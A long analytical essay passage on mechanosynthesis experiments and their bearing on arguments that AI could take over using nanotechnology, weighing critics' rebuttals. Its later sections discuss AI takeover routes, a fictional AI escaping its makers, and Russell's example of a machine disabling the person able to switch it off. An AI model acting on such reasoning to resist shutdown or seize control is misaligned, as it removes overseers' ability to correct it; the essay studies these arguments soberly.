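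The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such systems would eventually carry out, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency, but it did not call the idea impossible. Researchers could calculate how complex and how perfect the products would be, but they could not be confident in the results. The committee also thought it too early to say which lines of research would lead to machines that greatly outperformed biology. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theoretical models.

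An advocate could fairly reply that a lower bound is not a prediction of what people will eventually attain. Drexler needed to know only that some design would achieve an adequate error rate, not what the best possible rate was. But that design had to work, and in 2006 no experiment had tested even the basic reactions of a diamond-building machine. Freitas and Merkle accepted the committee's request and presented their list of problems as a research strategy in response.

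### Inverted-mode microscopy

In 2003, some months before the Drexler–Smalley letters appeared, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues showed that force alone could move strongly bonded atoms. They used an atomic force microscope, with no applied voltage, to pull chosen silicon atoms out of a surface and to put an atom back into a gap. But their probe was ordinary, and nobody could be sure how the atoms at its end were arranged.

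Uncertainty about the structure of the probe's tip is a serious problem for mechanosynthesis, because the tip is one of the reactants. In a conventional scanning tunnelling microscope, a sharp metal tip passes over a flat sample. The tip may pick up stray atoms or change shape whenever it touches something, so a reaction that works once may not work again.

*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025), from the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies, described a way around the problem by swapping the roles of the tip and the sample. The moving probe is blunt and carries the workpiece, and the sharp objects are molecules of the same design standing on the sample.

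The probe is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. The team heats it to 1,200 °C, which cleans it and leaves a flat, crystalline patch tens of nanometres wide at its peak. Each molecule has a rigid cage of atoms for a body and three legs that bond to the sample. An iodine atom caps the pair of carbon atoms on top until the experimenters need them.

To change one place on the probe, which they call the build site, the experimenters go through these steps:

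1. They scan the probe across the sample. Each upright molecule traces out an image of the flat patch, just as a sharp tip would.
2. They choose a molecule and raise the voltage until its iodine cap comes off, leaving the carbon pair highly reactive.
3. They line up the molecule with the chosen atoms on the probe.
4. They set the voltage to zero, bring the two surfaces together by a fraction of a nanometre and draw them apart again.
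5. They take another image. If nothing has changed, they repeat the approach 0.05 nm deeper.
6. When something has changed, they move the probe over a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

Many of the molecules land badly, with their heads down or their legs in the wrong place. These molecules produce faint images or none, so the experimenters can avoid them.

### Removing one hydrogen atom

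Barrera and colleagues began with a probe whose surface they had capped with hydrogen. Hydrogen bonds more strongly to the molecule's carbon than to silicon, by about 2 electronvolts, but when the probe and molecule are far apart, a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps the hydrogen from transferring. At the experiment's temperature of 4.4 K, that barrier is more than 3,000 times the typical thermal energy. As the surfaces approach each other, the barrier shrinks and then vanishes, and the hydrogen atom transfers to the molecule.

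In this experiment, the microscope's motion drives the reaction, as heat does in a flask. Smalley doubted that pushing in a few directions could guide a reaction involving many atoms, but here pushing in one direction was enough.

The team removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials (96 per cent). In the remaining trial the molecule broke, the experimenters pushed too far, and a large area of the probe lost its hydrogen. According to the supplement to their paper, only 20 of the 27 atoms were the ones they had aimed at, so they removed the right atom in 71 per cent of trials.

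They then removed a second atom near the first. An atom came out in all 24 trials, and it was the intended one in 21. If both rates hold, a builder who needs two particular gaps would get them at the first attempt about 62 per cent of the time (20/28 × 21/24). Some misses are easy to repair, because scanning can shift a gap from one atom to its partner in the same pair.

### Placing carbon

In May 2026 the company's researchers reported adding atoms in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026). They first used voltage pulses to remove two neighbouring hydrogen atoms from a capped silicon probe, then brought up an activated molecule at zero voltage and 4 K. The molecule's pair of carbon atoms bonded to the exposed silicon, detached from the rest of the molecule as the surfaces separated, and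 settled across the gap.

The release step bears on Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. As the surfaces separate, a silicon atom pulls on one end of the carbon pair and the molecule's germanium atom pulls on the other, and the weaker bond should break. In practice, the tool nearly always released the carbon, although the calculated bond energies, taken at face value, suggest that it would keep it. Cowie and colleagues calculated 5.139 electronvolts for the silicon–carbon bond and 5.200 for the germanium–carbon bond.

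The team recognised that the two energies are too close for a simple calculation to predict whether the tool would work. The result helps Drexler on stickiness. It also supports Moriarty and Jones's demand for experiments, because a designer who relied on the two energies would have rejected a tool that works.

Once in place, the carbon pairs stayed put for days to weeks at 4 K. The team arranged nine of them in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair to one already on the surface, which created a new carbon–carbon bond and a chain of four carbon atoms. Their most demanding product was two such chains side by side, which takes four successive additions:

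| Addition | Successes | Yield | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| First pair extended to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Second pair extended to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Nine of the 24 failures happened because the tool removed a nearby hydrogen atom instead of delivering its carbon. Such side reactions were uncommon at these sites.

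Because the microscope does not identify chemicals directly, the team inferred what it had made by comparing its images with simulated ones, watching how the tool's own image changed, and ruling out other structures. The case for the single carbon pair is strong, partly because other methods have produced the same structure. The four-atom chain is new, and its simulated image has a feature that the real images lack, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution.

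### A tool that only removes silicon

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the same tool on bare silicon, with no hydrogen caps. The tool was much less predictable there. When aimed at the middle of a pair of silicon atoms, it delivered its carbon in 107 of 197 attempts (54 per cent). In many other attempts, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface.

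They then replaced the germanium atom in the tool's cage with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool never delivered its carbon, so the redesign had stopped the unwanted reaction. It removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K (−196 °C), the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

Even with a perfect score in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The score also covers only which reaction took place. Sometimes a single approach dislodged two silicon atoms and left one loose on the surface. In one such case the team found the stray atom and removed it with another tool. With this method they removed about ten atoms in sequence to cut an L-shaped gap.

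The bare surface also behaved much as Moriarty's argument implies. When the team removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind rearranged to form a new pair across the gap. A builder has to predict or prevent such changes. Hydrogen caps seem to help a great deal, since Cowie and colleagues almost never saw silicon come out of their capped surface.

### From four steps to a hundred

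The four yields in the carbon experiment multiply to:

0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70

A builder who starts with a clean site and stops at the first failure would finish the pair of chains about 70 per cent of the time. The success rates for the later steps come from few trials, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 58 to 83 per cent.

A 70 per cent success rate is impressive for an eight-atom structure made by hand, but the chance of success falls quickly as the number of steps grows. If each step works 93 per cent of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps without a failure is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07 per cent. An even chance of completing 100 steps would require 99.3 per cent reliability at each step, and an even chance of completing a million would require fewer than one failure per million steps.

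These figures assume that nobody looks at the work until it is finished. In the experiments, people looked after every step. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *r* the share of failures that the builder can undo in order to try again. An attempt either succeeds, fails in a way that returns the builder to the starting point, or ruins the piece. The chance that a step eventually succeeds is then:

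*p* / (1 − *r*(1 − *p*))

If each attempt at a step succeeds 93 per cent of the time, and the builder can undo 90 per cent of failures and try again, each step eventually succeeds 99.25 per cent of the time and all 100 steps succeed about 47 per cent of the time. If the builder can undo 99 per cent of failures, the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to about 93 per cent. Retrying adds little work, because even a builder who can undo every failure needs only about 108 attempts on average for 100 steps.

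The length of a reliable sequence therefore depends mostly on the failures that nobody can undo, and the experiments provide little evidence of how common these are. Removing a stray silicon atom is one demonstrated repair, but Cowie and colleagues did not report taking a misplaced carbon pair off the surface and trying again.

Another remedy is to build small parts, throw away the bad ones and join the good ones. If 70 per cent of four-step parts came out right, making 25 good ones would take about 36 attempts, and each error would spoil only one part. Drexler's proposed factories would work roughly like this, building small parts into larger ones. But this method requires detaching the parts and joining them reliably, and the company's papers describe neither operation.

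### How far to trust the results

All three papers are preprints from a company that hopes to sell the technology. In a conference abstract of June 2026, Thanabalasingam, Barrera and colleagues (2026) listed the hydrogen paper as submitted for peer review. Future Timeline (2026), a website about emerging technology, reported that month that the carbon paper had not yet been peer reviewed. Blue and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, to simulate reviewers' comments on their draft, but this is not a substitute for peer review.

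The company has filed patents and treats the underlying data as its intellectual property, although outside researchers may ask for more. Freitas, Merkle and Allis co-wrote all three papers, and Allis had worked on the theory for over 22 years, according to Future Timeline. The three researchers have strong reasons to want the experiments to succeed.

None of this makes the results unlikely. The papers describe the apparatus in detail, report failures and include unflattering numbers. Another laboratory with a low-temperature microscope could in principle repeat the work if it could obtain the molecules. Independent replication is the most important check, and Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic account in a newsletter about cryonics (the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival), still lists it as an open question.

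### Which objections the experiments answer

If the results hold up, they refute the claim that a machine needs enzymes or water to make chosen bonds by positioning molecules. The tools worked in a vacuum, picked out particular sites and released what they carried. Biostasis reasonably concludes that the fat-fingers and sticky-fingers problems have turned out to be matters of design, at least in these limited systems.

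Inverted-mode microscopy also deals with the problem of the unknown probe, since the experimenters can inspect both sides before and after each reaction. The progress came by the hard route that Moriarty favoured, although the company's tools are made by ordinary chemistry.

The experiments cover only some of the steps in Jones's machine code. The team can uncap a site, move a building block to it and bond it there. The team does not pick up blocks from a reservoir, because each tool molecule arrives loaded with one pair of carbon atoms and is spent after delivering them. A long job would require reloading the tools or continually supplying new ones. Freitas and Merkle have calculated how reloading might work, but these experiments did not attempt it.

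The range of reactions remains small. The papers report removing hydrogen and silicon and adding carbon pairs, all on silicon surfaces. The company's chemists have also made a molecule that carries single carbon atoms with two hydrogens attached. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes this unit as nearly the smallest building block for carbon structures. The company has not yet reported building diamond, and its results do not weaken Moriarty's doubt about extending the method to most other materials.

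Unwanted reactions are enormously faster at room temperature than at 77 K, even though, by the spring formula, a tool wobbles only about twice as far. For example, a reaction that has to cross a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts and gets 10¹³ chances a second, a typical rate for vibrating atoms, would happen less than once in a trillion years at 77 K but about 40,000 times a second at room temperature. The cold experiments therefore cannot show which structures and tools would survive in a room-temperature factory. An advocate could propose running the factory cold, which would take considerable energy, but would then have to drop any claim about making things at room temperature.

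Jones's questions about moving parts also remain open, because the company has not built any moving parts, such as molecular gears or bearings, whose friction could be measured. The experiments provide early data on two of the four quantities that the 2006 committee could not predict. They give error rates for a few reactions and add slightly to the range of reactions, but they are not a useful guide to the speed or energy efficiency of a factory.

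The gap is widest in speed. A microscope that placed one carbon pair every minute without stopping would need about 48 billion years to place a microgram of carbon. At Drexler's intended rate of a million operations a second, a single tool would still take about 800 years. A factory producing a kilogram of carbon structures an hour would need about seven million billion such tools working at once.

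Nobody could make that many tools one at a time with a microscope, so the full proposal depends on tools that help make more tools, or on some other way to mass-produce them and arrange them in working order. Chemists can already make the company's molecules in bulk, which may solve part of the problem, but they cannot yet make the arms that would hold and steer each molecule separately. The experiments used one large microscope for that job.

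## Refuting the nanobot scenario in the argument for AI risk

Drexler's ideas are also part of a dispute over whether artificial intelligence could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks an AI far more capable than people would do so unless its makers knew how to give it safe goals, and he believes they do not know how. When asked how a computer program could defeat humanity, he often gives an example involving microscopic machines. In 2023 two bloggers argued in technical detail that such machines are unlikely to work, and their readers disagreed about how much of Yudkowsky's argument depends on the machines.

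### What the example is for

Yudkowsky set out his case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can think about any subject as well as people can. In the second point, he makes the general claim that a sufficiently capable AI with some way of influencing the outside world would easily gain overwhelming power, without depending on human infrastructure. He usually gives nanotechnology as a "concrete example" because he thinks detailed analysis has established lower bounds on what it could do, and that those bounds are "sufficient to carry the point".

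Yudkowsky is therefore using the example as evidence as well as illustration. If physics permits what the example describes, an AI that could work out the engineering would have at least one way to win. Refuting the example does not refute the general claim, but it removes the main evidence from physics that Yudkowsky offers for it.

He also uses nanotechnology as a measure of ability. For instance, he says an AI could not learn to build it by failing a million times, because each failure would cost too much. Any other task of similar difficulty would work as well in that example.

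Some of Yudkowsky's own readers disliked the example. *For FAI* ("friendly AI") is a 2013 post on LessWrong, the forum he founded, by someone who designed new arrangements of atoms for a living. It called nanotechnology a burdensome detail, meaning one that makes a story more vivid but less probable, because a takeover using nanotechnology cannot be more likely than a takeover by any means at all. The writer already believed that a smarter-than-human AI could take control by manipulating and out-planning people, and worried that talk of nanobots would put off physicists.

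A commenter replied that nanotechnology was only one of a dozen technologies an AI might use, so the chance that at least one would work was pretty high. The commenter is right that each additional scenario makes it more likely that at least one will come true, even though each added detail makes a particular scenario less likely.

### bhauth's chemical objections

The blogger bhauth argued in 2023 that grey goo is unlikely. The post opens with Yudkowsky's remark that Smalley, in the earlier nanotechnology debate, "made up an unworkable approach and argued against it". This fairly describes Smalley's argument about fingers, but not his final letter about the short list of reliable reactions.

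By "nanobots" bhauth means microscopic machines that copy themselves and are superior to living things because they work in some fundamentally different way. The post goes through more than a dozen proposed differences. Its main objections are these:

- **Dry machinery.** At this scale, parts stick together unless a liquid separates them. A vacuum would be worse, because a cell-sized machine would let in some gas whenever it took in raw materials, and pumping the gas out would use too much energy to compete with ordinary life.
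- **Diamond.** Adding carbon to diamond at room temperature takes extremely reactive ingredients, which need the vacuum that bhauth has just ruled out. Nor is there a way to remove the carbon again at low temperature, so it is unclear how a machine with a diamond shell could open up to reproduce.
- **Rigid arms.** The machine has to make its own fuel and ingredients, which takes selective catalysts. These must change shape to grip and release molecules, but anything that flexible shakes violently at room temperature, so an arm cannot use it to place atoms precisely.

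According to bhauth, a machine that solved these problems would need enzymes and a ribosome anyway, and its mechanical arms would add nothing useful. More generally, bhauth presumes that if a cell could benefit from a mechanism, some organism probably already uses it.

These objections address something Drexler no longer proposes. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported his view that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. In a comment on a journal article, Drexler called the grey-goo scenarios popular fantasies that grew out of statements in his first book, and said the ideas behind those statements were obsolete within a few years. A factory weighing a kilogram could have thick walls and large pumps, so the vacuum objection is much weaker against it. But Yudkowsky's example involves tiny machines that copy themselves in the open,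 and bhauth's description fits those fairly well.

### Replies from people who had read *Nanosystems*

Thomas Kwa, who said he was no expert in chemistry, complained that bhauth barely engaged with the feasibility studies in *Nanosystems*. He thought the first four objections, about melting, rare materials, metal surfaces and electric motors, had nothing to do with Drexler's designs. He also suggested that a machine that places atoms precisely would not need selective catalysts.

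bhauth answered that this does not follow, and later explained why. The barrier to a reaction has two parts:

Δ*G* = Δ*H* − *T*Δ*S*

Δ*G* is the free energy needed to reach the highest-energy point of the reaction, and it largely determines the reaction's speed. The entropy term, *T*Δ*S*, reflects how unlikely the molecules are to line up by chance. The enthalpy term, Δ*H*, is mostly the energy needed to strain or break bonds. Holding the molecules in position lowers only the entropy contribution to Δ*G*, whereas a catalyst can also lower the enthalpy contribution.

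This answers what Kwa wrote well, but it is weaker against Drexler, whose machines would push the molecules together as well as hold them. In the Ottawa company's later hydrogen experiment, pushing removed the energy barrier, at least for one very reactive tool at 4 K. Kwa also asked what was wrong with the published designs for diamond-building tools, which do not resemble enzymes, and bhauth referred him back to the section on diamond. Kwa advised making fewer points and choosing them more carefully, since each one had subtleties that only an expert could judge.

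A commenter called Muireall made a more focused objection, that heat would typically shift the sliding rods in Drexler's mechanical computer by about 0.7 nm, enough to cause an error. Another commenter, anithite, checked the book and found that the design includes knobs that limit how far each rod can move. Muireall then conceded that the original statement was wrong if the mechanism worked as described, but maintained that Drexler had greatly underestimated the energy such a computer would waste. Muireall later calculated that the minimum was 100 to 1,000 times Drexler's figure.

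If Muireall is right, Drexler's lower bound for computers is too high. Muireall accepted that a larger and slower version would eventually work, but it might not be competitive with ordinary transistors. Yudkowsky should take this sort of objection more seriously than a general list of difficulties, because he relies on the lower bounds.

Another commenter, Roko, mocked the approach by proposing a companion post called "Organic Life is Unlikely". The joke is a little unfair. An argument that tiny self-copying machines cannot exist must not also rule out bacteria, and bhauth's doesn't, because bhauth objects only to the ways nanobots would differ from bacteria.

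### Replies from people who did not need nanobots

Other readers said it hardly mattered whether bhauth was right. Steven Byrnes wanted to know whether an AI could use nanotechnology to wipe out humanity, and whether it could then keep itself running without people. He thought existing biology showed that both were possible, since diseases kill people and molecules assemble themselves into human brains. In his view, an AI would not need machines that could outcompete every microbe on Earth.

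Vladimir Nesov said that people on LessWrong usually mention nanotechnology as a fast way to manufacture things. An AI that can design machines thousands of times faster than people would still have to build them, and compact, versatile factories would remove the manufacturing delay. He thinks many independent methods could get the same result, and that together they remain just as effective even if some turn out to be infeasible.

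bhauth's actual conclusion is compatible with both replies. The post says explicitly that a superintelligent AI might have other plausible routes to taking over, and that only worrying about grey goo is a waste of time. Looking back later, bhauth had not changed any of the technical points, and said that they rested on solid foundations and redundant arguments.

The post is weaker where bhauth anticipates the objection that a superintelligence might find a solution bhauth had missed. bhauth responds by asking what would happen if it found a way to travel faster than light. As David Manheim pointed out in the comments, the speed of light is a fundamental limit. It rules out every design for a spaceship that would exceed it, and bhauth has no comparable law against nanobots.

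### titotal on the state of the research

titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, looked at what researchers had achieved. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), he reports that Yudkowsky seems to have invented the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in about 2021, and that a search of the scientific literature found no other use of it. He therefore examined the closest real research, the work on diamond mechanosynthesis by Freitas, Merkle and their collaborators.

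The group had hoped to be assembling structures in large numbers by 2023 and selling nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all the publications it listed were theoretical. He describes one paper on a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. In the simulations, two such tools would fuse if they met, and pulling a tool away was more likely to take the carbon with it than to leave it behind, because that took less energy. The germanium version failed in four of five simulated attempts, and the silicon version failed every time. However, a later paper claimed that a better simulation showed the germanium tool working reliably.

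Moriarty told titotal why his experiments had moved from diamond to silicon. After ten months, his group had only a few poorly resolved images of a diamond surface. Researchers working on silicon can repair a damaged probe by pressing it gently into the sample, but with diamond they have to move the probe to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. A theorist could easily miss this sort of obstacle.

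titotal concluded that, at the current rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away if they were possible at all. He also noted that Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. The essay is persuasive about how little anyone had built by 2023, though titotal was too quick to call the research "fairly dead". Commenters knew of at least two companies still pursuing it, and the Ottawa team has since reported placing carbon pairs on silicon.

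The conclusion is harder to apply to Yudkowsky's claim, which is about what an AI with far more than human ability could do. When titotal considers whether AI could speed up the work, he looks only at roughly the next decade and assumes that AI will not rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability (an "intelligence explosion"). He has therefore assessed a narrower version of the claim. His remarks on a much more powerful AI are brief, and he says readers should treat them with great caution.

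Building with diamond is also only a narrow version of Drexler's proposal. A commenter quoted a passage from *Nanosystems* in which Drexler says that diamond "serves chiefly as a test case". Failure with a material chosen for its difficulty is fairly weak evidence that easier materials would fail, unless they share whatever made diamond difficult.

One reader complained that titotal presented the essay as a response to AI risk but spent most of it on what human researchers could do in the near future. titotal replied that he had never claimed the essay was "a conclusive debunking of AI risk as a whole", and accurately described it as only an investigation of one method that Yudkowsky had proposed.

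titotal also posted his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where discussion showed that he and one of his critics disagreed less than it had seemed. The critic gave diamond nanofactories about a 5 per cent chance, and titotal gave them between 0 and 10 per cent. titotal was also more than 95 per cent confident that some self-replicating thing more impressive than bacteria was physically possible. The two mainly disagreed about whether a million superintelligent AIs could invent such a thing within a few years.

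### Can thinking replace experiments?

The person running a molecular nanotechnology company joined the discussion on LessWrong and said they could not. The most accurate simulations of mechanosynthesis would take computing time proportional to the seventh power of the number of electrons, so doubling the electrons would multiply that time by 128. Faster methods take time proportional to the third or fourth power, but their errors are often larger than the energy differences that decide which reaction occurs.

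In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky made fun of critics who once doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. The AI system AlphaFold 2 now does this very well. But it learned from a large collection of protein structures from laboratory experiments, and nobody has a similar collection for diamond-building reactions. The company head expected collecting this data to take years of laboratory work, whether people or an AI did the thinking.

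An opponent proposed a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers have perfect memories and a billion years to think, but limited computing power and almost no experiments. The opponent guessed that they would have a 40 per cent chance of designing working nanotechnology. The company head said they would have no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

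The comparison goes too far, because known physical laws largely determine how atoms react, whereas you can't work out from any law how many fingers a stranger has raised. Still, knowing the laws does not help much if the calculation is too large for anyone to carry out. The carbon experiments of 2026 support the company head on this point, since whether the tool would release its carbon depended on two bond energies that were too close for calculation to settle the question. An AI might avoid this problem by choosing only reactions in which the energies differ widely, if there are enough of them.

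### Adding up steps and routes

One commenter who admired bhauth's post said that it had a "major conjunction problem". To show that no nanobot could work, nearly all of its objections have to be right, because each closes off a different way out. Suppose there are ten such steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

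All the numbers here are invented. The same commenter added that the post mostly criticizes specific designs, such as diamond machines and tiny 3D printers, which are much narrower than grey goo in general.

When several objections apply to the same design, only one has to be right for the design to fail. A cell-sized machine with a diamond shell fails if it cannot keep a vacuum, make its reactive ingredients, or open its shell. If each objection has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. bhauth can therefore be nearly certain that this design fails while being much less certain that every design does.

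Donald Hobson reminded bhauth that a single working plan would be enough to make nanobots possible. An AI would likewise need only one way to defeat humanity. Suppose it has five independent routes, each with a 20 per cent chance of working:

- With all five routes, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent.
- With one route removed, it is 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 per cent.

A critic who completely refutes nanobots would then have lowered the total by only eight points.

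Both calculations assume independence, which could fail on either side if the claims share a premise. One reader noticed that bhauth's objections rely on the idea that life has already explored the useful possibilities. Suppose this idea has an 80 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, all ten objections are right, and if it is false, each independently has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Each objection still has a 90 per cent chance of being right overall (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), but the chance that all ten are right is about 80 per cent, compared with 35 per cent if they were fully independent.

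The idea is open to doubt because evolution works through small changes, each of which has to produce a viable organism, whereas an engineer can change many parts at once. In the 2013 discussion under *For FAI*, someone pointed out that a jet outperforms anything that evolved to fly. A biologist replied that jets depend on petroleum and heavy industry, which no bird could have used. That reply supports bhauth's case against a nanobot that has to live on what it finds in nature, but not against a machine in a factory.

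On Yudkowsky's side, the routes might all require an AI to develop new technology quickly, without years of experiments that people would notice. Suppose this is possible with a probability of 50 per cent, and that each of the five routes then has a 40 per cent chance of working. If it is not possible, they all fail. Each route still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 67 per cent to:

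0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 46 per cent

If one route fails because of a peculiarity of diamond, the total falls to 44 per cent. If it fails for an unknown reason, the probability of the shared premise also falls, from 50 to 37.5 per cent, and the total falls to 33 per cent. If a critic refutes the premise itself, the total is zero. titotal's material on slow experiments could therefore weaken Yudkowsky's argument more than his material on diamond, provided that it also applies to a far more capable AI.

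Advocates can answer that some routes do not need new technology. For example, the writer of the 2013 post thought an AI could win by political manipulation. Refuting this premise would not rule out such a route, although the route might depend on another premise, such as people continuing to trust the AI.

### The story in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a much longer illustration in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They first make a general argument about why advanced AI is dangerous, then tell a story about a fictional AI named Sable that escapes its makers' control and eventually destroys humanity, and finally call for people to stop building advanced AI. They present the story as one way events might go and do not claim to know the details in advance.

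Yudkowsky often defends this kind of reasoning with a comparison to chess. A beginner playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to say which moves will do it. The comparison explains how someone can be confident of an outcome but unsure how it will happen. But people trust chess programs to win because they have seen them win many games, and there is no similar record of superintelligences taking over a world.

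In his review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander was sympathetic to the book's main argument but thought the story was needlessly dramatic. He particularly disliked the invented technique that suddenly makes the AI much more capable. If the technique is only part of the illustration, this is a complaint about storytelling, and slower progress could replace the technique in the story.

Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine Asterisk, thought the sudden jump also mattered to the argument. If AI improves gradually, people may be able to study weaker systems and correct their mistakes before they face a dangerous one. Max Harms, a colleague of the authors, replied that their case does not depend on a jump.

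Yudkowsky had already given a reason for this in *AGI Ruin*. However AI develops, there will be a first time that people run a system capable of killing them, and some problems may not appear in weaker systems. This only partly answers Collier. It shows that gradual progress does not guarantee safety, but the more gradual it is, the more the last safe system should resemble the first dangerous one. Her criticism is therefore relevant to how confident the authors should be, even if they are right that the jump is not essential.

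### When every example is optional

Some critics object that an argument becomes hard to test if its advocates can drop any example that fails. In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one of them imagines Alice, who says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, Alice says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She could still be right, but her listeners should become somewhat less confident in her.

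Someone replied that Alice's theory had always been sabotage, and that she mentioned the boilers only because people kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship. The critic's side had a good answer. If Alice listed the ten best ways to sink the ship and all ten proved impossible, everyone would agree that the danger had shrunk, so ruling out one should be at least some evidence that the danger is smaller.

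How much a refutation should count depends on which route it rules out. In the earlier example, five equally good routes gave a total chance of 67 per cent, and losing one left 59. If Alice's favourite route instead has a 50 per cent chance and the four others have 10 per cent each, the total is again 67 per cent, but losing the favourite leaves only 34. Yudkowsky says that he uses nanotechnology because the analysis behind it is unusually detailed. If it is also his most probable route, he can't treat its loss as trivial.

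In reply to the criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky said that he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria rather than "diamondoid" ones, because "diamondoid" made people worry that there was no known way to build diamond. titotal objected that covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are the most common kind in organic chemistry and that every bacterium is full of them. The new phrase avoids the objection about diamond, but it is less specific, so critics have much less to check.

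A critic can still test Yudkowsky's general claim, but only by targeting something broader than one machine. A reader of titotal's essay suggested an argument from energy. If the necessary bonds took more energy than any tiny device could supply, a whole class of devices would be impossible, however clever the designer. The same reader thought physics could also rule out an AI crashing the Moon into the Earth.

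Another participant identified a claim for which nanotechnology does seem to matter. In Yudkowsky's example, everyone dies at once, with no warning. Without some very compact way to manufacture things, an AI that wanted to survive on its own would first need mines, chip factories and power stations, or people willing to run them. If nanotechnology were infeasible, the sudden version would therefore be much less likely. A slower version, in which the AI spends years gaining control of ordinary industry, would be affected less, although people would have more time to notice and stop it.

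## Rebuttals of simplified AI-risk arguments and safety proposals

Many people who reject the argument for AI risk never mention nanobots. Some say a machine would have no motive to harm anyone, and others say people could always turn it off. A break-in by AI agents in July 2026 is evidence on both points. Critics also simplify proposals for making AI safe and the view that AI will change society slowly.

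### Why a machine would want to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. They say natural selection gave animals a survival instinct but did not shape AI, which can serve whatever goals people set for it. They also note that orangutans are clever but live largely alone, and conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues similarly and, according to Big Think, traces the fear of AI to an alpha-male way of thinking.

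This is a good answer to the Terminator films, in which a computer becomes self-aware and turns on humanity. But when LeCun shared the article on Facebook, a reader named Elliot Olds pointed out that researchers who worry about AI mostly make a different argument. Power and survival help with almost any goal, so a capable machine might seek them without any instinct to do so. Specialists call this instrumental convergence.

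Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, joined the discussion, which LessWrong preserves as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell offered a toy example. A machine gets a reward only for fetching coffee, somebody might switch it off on the way, and it has a button that disables that person. Let the reward be 1 and the chance that the person switches it off be *p*. The machine's expected reward is:

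- 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone
- 1 if it presses the button first

Pressing the button is better however small *p* is, although nobody has given the machine any hatred or survival instinct.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. In the toy example, this means adding a chance *q* that pressing the button makes the machine fail. Its expected reward from pressing is then 1 − *q*, so it should press only if *q* is smaller than *p*. If the person has a 1 per cent chance of interfering and the button has a 5 per cent chance of backfiring, the machine should leave the person alone. LeCun objected that designers would write safeguards into the objective. If the safeguard is a penalty for harming the person, any penalty larger than *p* makes pressing the worse choice.

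Both objections are correct, but neither refutes Russell's example. LeCun and Zador had inferred that machines without a certain drive would be safe, and one counterexample is enough to show that the inference is invalid. The example does not show that any real machine will behave this way, though Russell sometimes talked as if it did. LeCun quoted an interview in which Russell said that if you threaten a robot on its way to the coffee, "it's going to kill you".

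Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that this was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Zador had argued against a narrower version of the risk, in which the machine kills people, while granting that it might stop them from controlling it.

LeCun's better reply was about engineering. He said people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared this to building cars without brakes. If bad effects appeared, designers could change the objective, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell thought the Facebook case proved his own point, because capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. By the end, LeCun suggested that they might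 disagree only about the risk of somebody accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could change, and the evolution of horns and testosterone is irrelevant to that risk.

The debate made little further progress, and *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a later assessment, doubts that anyone significantly changed their mind. LeCun has since written on Twitter that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate", as Futurism reported. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a LessWrong post about his claim that people will remain the "apex species", repeats the argument that a machine might seek dominance as a means to some other end. LeCun's newer wording is better because it states what designers would install. But it also assumes that they can install it, and to support that he needs a method that would do so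 reliably.

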